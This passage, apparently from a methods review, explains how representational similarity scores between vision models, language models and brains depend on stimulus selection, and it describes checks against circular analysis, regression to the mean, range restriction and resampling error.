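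Wu and Khosla also developed a way to find out which properties of the sentences produce the agreement, which they call counterfactual RSA. Model A receives the original sentences, and its RDM is computed as usual. Model B receives both the originals and altered versions. For every pair of different sentences $i$ and $j$, the method takes B's distance between the original of $i$ and the altered version of $j$:

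$$D^{B,g}_{ij} = d\big(f_B(x_i),\ f_B(g(x_j))\big)$$

where $g$ is the alteration. The counterfactual score is the rank correlation between these distances and A's. If the alteration hardly moves the sentences in model B, the score stays close to ordinary RSA. If the alteration removes or reverses a contrast on which the two models agreed, the score falls.

Swapping who did what to whom, as in "The president advised the doctor" and "The doctor advised the president", hardly changed the RSA score. Rearranging clauses or reversing the order of two sentences also had little effect. Changing the logical scope, for example from "Nobody is riding the bicycle on one wheel" to "A person is riding the bicycle on one wheel", lowered the score from 0.43 to 0.18.

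Counterfactual RSA also depends on the mix of sentences in the test set. Suppose half the original sentences are negative and half are positive, and both models place sentences of the same kind closer together. Changing $j$ from negative to positive turns a same-kind pair into a mixed pair, so the contrast between negative and positive sentences now lowers the score instead of raising it. If that contrast supplied a share $p$ of the original agreement, the score would fall from 0.43 to $0.43(1-2p)$, and a fall to 0.18 would put $p$ at about 29%. If every original sentence were negative, the originals would contain no such contrast, and making them all positive might barely change the score.

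The bicycle sentences also use different words, whereas the president and doctor sentences use the same words in a different order. Wu and Khosla averaged each model's activations over all the words in a sentence, which probably makes such a swap harder to detect. Word order still matters to some extent, since fully scrambling one model's sentences lowered RSA from 0.47 to 0.22, while paraphrasing them lowered it only to 0.44. Wu and Khosla point out that the effect of logical scope grows in deeper layers, which suggests it reflects more than a change of vocabulary. A more direct test would compare this effect with that of swapping other, equally frequent words without changing the logic.

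When both models received the same lists of made-up words, RSA was still 0.31. Agreement at that level may come from spelling or from how the models split words into pieces. It can't come from a shared understanding of the world, because the lists have neither sentence structure nor meaningful words.

### From one dataset to another

If the score depends this much on the test set, a comparison between models on one dataset may not hold on another. Ciernik and colleagues tested this in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2025), using 64 vision models and 23 image datasets, including everyday photographs, aircraft, textures and medical images. For each dataset, they computed linear CKA between every pair of models, giving 2,016 scores. They then correlated these scores between pairs of datasets. A high correlation means that model pairs that are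 relatively similar on one dataset also tend to be relatively similar on the other.

The correlation averaged 0.76 over all pairs of datasets, with a standard deviation of 0.12. It measures only relative similarity. If three pairs of models scored 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 on one dataset and 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 on another, the correlation would be 1 even though every score had halved. The ordering of model pairs therefore carries over fairly well between datasets, but the scores do not. This makes the results more useful for judging which of two models is closer to a third than for quoting a level of agreement.

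How well the ordering carried over depended mainly on what the models were trained to do. The ordering was most stable among self-supervised models, and least stable when one model had learned from images with captions and the other from category labels. Architecture mattered little, and model size mattered somewhat more.

Ciernik and colleagues suggest that training with labels or captions ties a model's representation to particular categories, so its similarity to other models changes when a dataset contains different categories. Another explanation they consider is that the layer usually taken from self-supervised models is further from the final task. The effect of the training data is hard to separate from that of the objective, because only models trained with captions had learned from the largest datasets.

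Dataset content also mattered. The orderings from aircraft and medical images matched those from few other datasets. On ImageNet, many pairs of accurate models had quite different representations, but on datasets limited to one domain, such as flowers, models with similar accuracy usually had similar representations. The Platonic representation hypothesis, that better models become more alike, therefore fits some of these datasets much better than others.

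The dispersion ranking by Hosseini's group relies on one such pair, CLIP and its fine-tuned copy. If they behave like the pairs in Ciernik's study that match a model trained on captions with one trained on labels, their similarity could change considerably from one image collection to the next. The same four models might then rank different kinds of image highly on Wikipedia images than on COCO.

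## How selection alone can move a score, and the checks that expose it

The size of a test set and the quality of its captions can change a score even when nobody chose the inputs based on how well the models agree on them. Choosing inputs deliberately can change the score in more ways, without any change to the models. Most of these effects are familiar from statistics and neuroscience, and there is a fairly simple check for each.

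### Selecting and measuring with the same data

In circular analysis, or "double dipping", a researcher uses the same data to choose what to analyse and then to measure the effect. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues demonstrated the problem in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009), using fMRI recordings of people who looked at objects while doing one of two tasks. The researchers tried to work out both the kind of object and the task from the brain activity. They first used all the recordings to pick the voxels that responded differently in different conditions, then divided the recordings into a training half and a test half. Accuracy was above 90% for both the object and the task, where guessing gives 50%, but they got equivalent results when they replaced the recordings with random numbers.

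When Kriegeskorte's group chose the voxels with data independent of the test, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real recordings, accuracy for the task also fell to chance, but accuracy for the kind of object fell only to about 75%. Only the finding about the kind of object was real, and the circular analysis could not have shown this. Of 134 fMRI papers published in five leading journals in 2008, 42% contained at least one circular analysis, although the group did not think that all of those papers' main claims were wrong.

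Choosing images by agreement can also move a score through selection alone. Suppose ten models' agreement has a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.10 across images, and all of this variation comes from peculiarities of those ten models. The quarter of images with the highest agreement will average 0.63 and the quarter with the lowest 0.37. The first average is 1.7 times the second, but both quarters would average 0.50 in a new pool of unrelated models.

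Running the ten models again would not reveal the problem, because a neural network normally gives the same activations for the same image, so the whole gap would reappear. Noise in a brain scan changes from one scan to the next, which makes a second scan an independent test. Here the equivalent of noise is whatever is peculiar to the models in the pool, so an independent test needs other models, models of another kind of data, or brains.

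Meding and colleagues argue in *Trivial or impossible* that removing the easiest and hardest images did not trivially cause the drop in error consistency they measured, because any two models could still agree on the images that remained. But in the earlier example with eleven models, the expected score fell even though such agreement was still possible.

Circular selection can also distort comparisons between models. In another demonstration, Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a brain region that responded equally to conditions A and B and not at all to D. They selected voxels by the difference between A and D, then compared A with B. They found a significant but false difference in favour of A in 20 of 100 simulations, whereas a correct test would find one in about 5. Similarly, if a researcher selects images partly because DINOv2 is close to the consensus on them, DINOv2 may seem better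 aligned with language than an equally good vision model from outside the pool.

Researchers select layers as well as stimuli, and reporting only the best layer's score can inflate the result. Suppose a model has 24 layers with the same true score of 0.20, and each measured score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.03. The highest measured score will average about 0.26. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026), which compares vision models with brains and human judgments, avoids this by choosing the layer on one part of each dataset and reporting its score on another part with no stimuli in common. Hosseini and colleagues, by contrast, used whichever block of each language model aligned best with the vision models, and they don't mention using separate images to choose it.

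This kind of split removes the bias from choosing layers but not the bias from choosing individual stimuli, because the chosen stimuli are all on one side of it. It can still test a rule about stimuli. A researcher who notices in one half of a collection that models agree on uncluttered photographs could test that rule on the other half. To test a list of specific images, the researcher would need to hold out models instead.

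### Regression towards the mean

Real differences between images also look smaller in a second pool. If the scores follow a bell curve, the quarter of images with the highest agreement in one pool average 1.27 standard deviations above that pool's mean. If the two pools' scores correlate at 0.3, the same images average only about 0.38 standard deviations above the mean in the second pool (1.27 × 0.3). The proportion is the same under stricter selection, with the top tenth averaging 1.75 above the mean in the first pool and 0.53 in the second.

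This can look like convergence over time. Suppose a researcher collects the quarter of images on which 2023 models agreed least, then tests 2026 models on them. Agreement on these images averaged 1.27 standard deviations below the mean for the 2023 models. With the same correlation of 0.3, it will be 0.38 below the mean for the 2026 models, an apparent rise of 0.89, even if the newer models agree no more than the older ones over the whole collection.

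*Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes a similar error with neurons. A treatment has no significant effect on the population as a whole, but when researchers group the neurons by their activity before the treatment, the quiet ones seem to become more active.

The check is to measure newer models' agreement on the images ranked highest for agreement, the images ranked lowest, and a random set. If newer models agree more on images in general, agreement should rise in all three sets. If regression towards the mean is the only cause, agreement rises in the low-agreement set, falls by about as much in the high-agreement set, and stays the same in the random set.

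### A narrower range of distances

A correlation depends on how much the things being correlated vary. Suppose the distances between images in models A and B correlate at 0.6 over a large collection. A selected set has only half the spread of distances in model A, but the relation between the two models is otherwise unchanged. If $r$ is the original correlation and $u$ is the new spread divided by the old, the correlation becomes

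$$r' = \frac{r\,u}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}}$$

With $r = 0.6$ and $u = 0.5$, this is about 0.35. The drop is called range restriction. A set chosen for strong contrasts would have the opposite effect:

| Spread of distances in model A | Correlation between the models |
| --- | --- |
| Half the original | 0.35 |
| The original | 0.60 |
| Twice the original | 0.83 |

The score more than doubles between the first row and the last, although the relationship between the models stays the same. In every row, a pair of images that is one unit further apart in model A is on average 0.6 units further apart in model B, with the same scatter around that average. A unit here is one standard deviation of that model's distances over the original collection. The score is lower when the distances vary less because the same scatter is then larger relative to that variation.

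Besides comparing the spread of distances in the two sets, a researcher can fit a line in each set that predicts model B's distances from model A's. If the slope and the scatter around the line are the same in both sets, range restriction is enough to explain the difference in correlation. This check works best if the selection used only A's distances, because selecting on both models' distances can also change the slope.

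The high- and low-agreement sets can also be matched in advance for the spread of their distances. The swapping search that Hosseini, Casto and colleagues used could reject any swap that moves the spread in any model by more than, say, 5% from its value in a random set. If agreement still differed clearly between the two sets, a difference in spread would not be the reason. However, matching changes the question, because it may leave out much of a real similarity, such as when two models agree mainly because both separate animals from vehicles.

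### Comparing only the two ends

An experiment with only the most and least disputed images can make a weak relationship look strong. Suppose that over a whole collection, dispersion explains 9% of the variation in how well single images align with language (a correlation of 0.3 in size). The figures below come from the same relationship in each case:

| Images compared | Difference between the two groups | Correlation among the images kept | Variation explained |
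| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Upper and lower halves | 0.48 SD | 0.30 | 9% |
| Top and bottom quarters | 0.76 SD | 0.39 | 16% |
| Top and bottom tenths | 1.05 SD | 0.49 | 24% |

Comparing the images with the highest and lowest dispersion is a sensible way to test for a relationship because it needs fewer images, but it doesn't reliably show how much dispersion matters for an ordinary image.

Comparing with a random set shows which end of the ranking is unusual. Hosseini and colleagues write that alignment on the low-dispersion set was up to twice as high as on the random and high-dispersion sets. If those two sets scored about the same, dispersion would matter mainly among the images on which vision models agree most, and alignment would not decline gradually across the ranking.

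Their test of removing a quarter of the images could distinguish a steady decline in alignment as dispersion rises from a single drop after the least dispersed quarter. If alignment were a simple average over images and the four quarters, from least to most dispersed, scored 0.20, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.10, removing the most dispersed quarter would raise the average by 7%, and removing the least dispersed would lower it by 20%. With a steady decline, the two changes would be equal in size. The comparison would first need a correction for the smaller size of the trimmed sets.

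More direct evidence would come from dividing the whole ranking into, say, eight groups of 128 images and plotting alignment for each, which medical researchers call a dose-response curve. Because the groups are equal, their size would affect every point in the same way, and a steady slope would be hard to attribute to a few odd images at one end of the ranking.

Differences in size and reliability between sets can also compound. Suppose one set's smaller size raises its score by 18%, and its captions have a reliability of 0.8, compared with 0.6 for the other set's. The two effects multiply, so the first set scores about 57% higher even though the models share the same structure on both sets. Matching the number of images removes the size effect, and averaging several captions or correcting for reliability reduces the reliability effect.

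### Would other stimuli give the same result?

Even when stimuli are chosen at random, another draw would give a somewhat different score. In *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2023) simulated two models that predicted brain data equally well over 1,000 stimuli, then ran experiments with smaller samples of those stimuli. Tests that allowed for variation between people, but not between stimuli, often resulted in the false conclusion that one model was better. The false positive rate grew with the number of simulated people and reached 60% with 40 of them.

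Testing more people made the problem worse because one of the two models does predict a little better on any particular sample of stimuli. The extra data measure that small difference more precisely, so it becomes statistically significant, even though it reflects the choice of stimuli and not a general difference between the models.

The solution is to resample the stimuli too. A bootstrap draws many new lists of stimuli from the existing one, with repeats allowed, and recomputes the score for each to see how much it varies. When a stimulus appears twice on a list, Schütt and colleagues leave out its distance to itself.

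Resampling people and stimuli together has a complication. The true variance of a result has three parts, from the choice of people, the choice of stimuli, and measurement noise (which here includes any tendency of particular people to respond differently to particular stimuli). A simple two-way bootstrap counts the noise three times. Schütt and colleagues correct for this by combining it with two bootstraps that resample only people or only stimuli:

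$$\hat\sigma^2_{corrected} = 2\,(\hat\sigma^2_{people} + \hat\sigma^2_{stimuli}) - \hat\sigma^2_{both}$$

For example, suppose the three parts of the variance are 2, 4 and 1, where the 1 is noise, so the true variance is 7. Each one-way bootstrap includes one of the first two parts plus the noise, which gives 2 + 1 = 3 and 4 + 1 = 5. The two-way bootstrap counts the noise three times, which gives 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. The corrected estimate is 2 × (3 + 5) − 9 = 7. In the simulations, the method was accurate with at least 20 people and 40 stimuli.

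Models could take the place of people in a comparison between neural networks. Four vision models would be far too few to estimate how much results vary between models, but 1,024 images are plenty for resampling stimuli.

Resampling with replacement can inflate scores based on shared nearest neighbours, because an image drawn twice has its own copy as its nearest neighbour in every model. In a resampled list of 1,024 images, about 63% of the entries have at least one copy, so even unrelated models would seem to share many nearest neighbours. One could exclude the copies when finding neighbours, or draw smaller samples without repeats.

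A bootstrap also assumes that the stimuli are a random sample, which a selected set is not. Resampling only the 80 images that a search has chosen would underestimate the uncertainty, because a different starting collection would have led to a different 80. Each round has to draw a new starting collection, repeat the search and then measure the outcome. If the selection and the outcome use the same models, repeating the search does not remove the circularity, because every round has the same bias.

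### Testing the procedure on a known answer

Model recovery checks whether a comparison method can identify the right model when researchers already know which one it is. They use one model to generate artificial data, then run the full analysis as if the data came from people. If the method works, it should rank that model first.

Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, did this with 20 vision models and a large collection of human judgments about objects. In each trial, a person had seen three photographs and picked the odd one out. To predict these choices, a model calculates the similarity $S$ between each pair of photographs. The probability that photograph $a$ is the odd one out depends on how similar the other two are:

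$$p(a) = \frac{e^{S_{bc}/T}}{e^{S_{ab}/T} + e^{S_{ac}/T} + e^{S_{bc}/T}}$$

where $T$ controls how random the choices are. The study went as follows:

1. For each model, fit a linear transformation of its representations to 4.5 million human judgments.
2. Adjust $T$ so that simulated choices are about as variable as people's.
3. Pick one of the 20 models and generate artificial choices from it.
4. Fit all 20 models to those choices from scratch, and test them on images not used for fitting.
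5. Record whether the model that generated the choices predicts them best.

Each of the 20 models generated data for 30 random samples of stimuli, giving 600 simulations per dataset size. With a few thousand trials, the procedure found the right model less than 20% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. The rate was still below 50% with 100,000 trials and below 80% with 4.2 million.

The analysis also erred in a consistent way, often crediting one version of CLIP with data that other models had generated. Reducing every model to the same number of dimensions did not help. Less flexible fitting made the models easier to tell apart but worse at predicting people's choices.

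Testing on new images was therefore not enough to identify the right model, even though it protects against overfitting. A flexible transformation can make different models' predictions nearly the same. The exact rates apply to these models and this task, and Avitan and Golan caution that the size of the problem for brain recordings is unknown. They also note that in a real experiment none of the candidate models is the true one, so passing a recovery test is necessary but not sufficient.

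These trials used random photographs, not ones selected by agreement, but the same approach would be valuable for the studies that did select. In the brain experiments, for instance, researchers could generate artificial responses from one of the seven language models, add realistic noise, and run the whole analysis on the low-agreement sentences. If the model that generated the responses did not stand out, the failure of any model to stand out in the real brain data would be weak evidence for universality.

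The most useful simulation for testing the dispersion ranking would have no real effect built in. A researcher could generate four artificial vision models and a language model that share the same proportion of their structure on every image, then rank the images and measure alignment as in the original study. Any gap between the low- and high-dispersion sets would come from the procedure, so the gap measured in real models would have to be larger to suggest a real effect.

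### The studies and their checks

| Check | *Trivial or impossible* | Hosseini, Casto and colleagues | Hosseini and colleagues | *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comparison with a random or complete set | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Outcome measured on systems that did not select the stimuli | No | Yes, brains | Partly, language models | Yes, human ratings |
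| Agreement tested in models outside the pool | No | Yes, in the reversed experiment | Yes, one left out at a time | Yes, separate pools |
| Separate stimuli for fitting and scoring | No fitting needed | Yes | No | Yes |
| More than one dataset | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Results between the two extremes | Yes, the in-between images | Random set only | Random set and trimmed sets | Yes |

The third study gets only "partly" for the outcome because every comparison with a language model also involves one of the four vision models that ranked the images. The last study avoids several of these problems because it scored every test image and did not need to compare selected sets.

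The table does not include matching the spread of distances. None of the three studies that compared selected sets reports this check among its main results, though range restriction could explain much of the difference in scores between the sets.

### How much each check adds

A check is worth most when a false finding would probably fail it. Suppose a researcher considers it equally likely that the gap between low- and high-dispersion images is general, or that it is peculiar to the four models and 1,024 images in the study. The probabilities below are invented, but they show how much the choice of a second experiment matters:

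| Second experiment | Chance of a gap if the effect is general | Chance of a gap if it is peculiar to the study | Probability that it is general after seeing a gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Similar criterion, same models and images | 97% | 95% | 51% |
| Same models, new images | 85% | 50% | 63% |
| New models, same images | 85% | 40% | 68% |
| New models, new images | 80% | 10% | 89% |

A researcher who switches to a similar criterion, such as PC1 in place of the mean, would expect to see the gap again whether or not it is real. Testing new models on the same images could reproduce a gap caused by bad captions, and testing the same models on new images could reproduce one caused by quirks of those models. Changing both the models and the images removes both explanations, as long as the new models are not close relatives of the old ones and the new images come from a different source.

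The best check is therefore a new pool of models on a new dataset. The second best is a new pool on the original images, because the peculiarities of a small pool are the most direct cause of circular results and other vision models are easy to obtain. A simulation of the whole procedure is a close third. It can reveal biases that nobody anticipated, including those that a new pool would miss because they come from the method itself and affect all models alike.

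Matching sets for spread, size and reliability is somewhat less valuable, because each match removes only one explanation. It is still essential when the sets clearly differ in these respects, because a new pool would show the same range restriction. Random sets and dose-response curves mostly help to judge the size and shape of an effect, not whether it is general, but they take so little extra work that there is little reason to omit them. Resampling the stimuli also takes little work and gives a realistic margin of error, but it cannot correct a biased selection.

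### When it makes sense to select

Choosing stimuli can still be legitimate. Kriegeskorte and colleagues call selective analysis "a powerful tool" and consider it justified whenever the result would be statistically independent of the selection if there were no effect.

One good use of selecting inputs is to tell models apart, as Golan's group did with controversial stimuli, which are designed to make models disagree. Avitan and Golan recommend such stimuli as one way to improve the poor recovery rates they found.

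Selection is also useful for finding structure that systems share. If images chosen using one group of models also produce higher agreement in another group, or in brains, a researcher can examine what those images have in common. The size of the effect depends on how extreme the selection was, so the result shows that some images produce more agreement than others, not how much the models agree.

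A set of inputs selected for high or low agreement cannot by itself give an estimate of typical agreement, and averaging a high-agreement set with a low-agreement set does not fix this. In the sentence experiments by Hosseini, Casto and colleagues, the midpoint between the two sets is 1.30, well above the 1.097 for random sentences.

A researcher who knows how likely each stimulus was to enter the test can still correct for the selection. Suppose a test uses 100 images from the most disputed tenth of a collection and 100 from the other nine tenths. If agreement averages 0.20 in the first group and 0.60 in the second, the plain average is 0.40. Weighting each group by its share of the collection gives 0.56, the correct estimate for a typical image. Pollsters make the same adjustment after interviewing extra people from a small group. The adjustment works for scores that belong to single images,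 such as the cosine between two models' aligned representations. RSA and CKA need a random sample because they also depend on the distances between images in different groups, and weighting the two groups' separate scores leaves those distances out.
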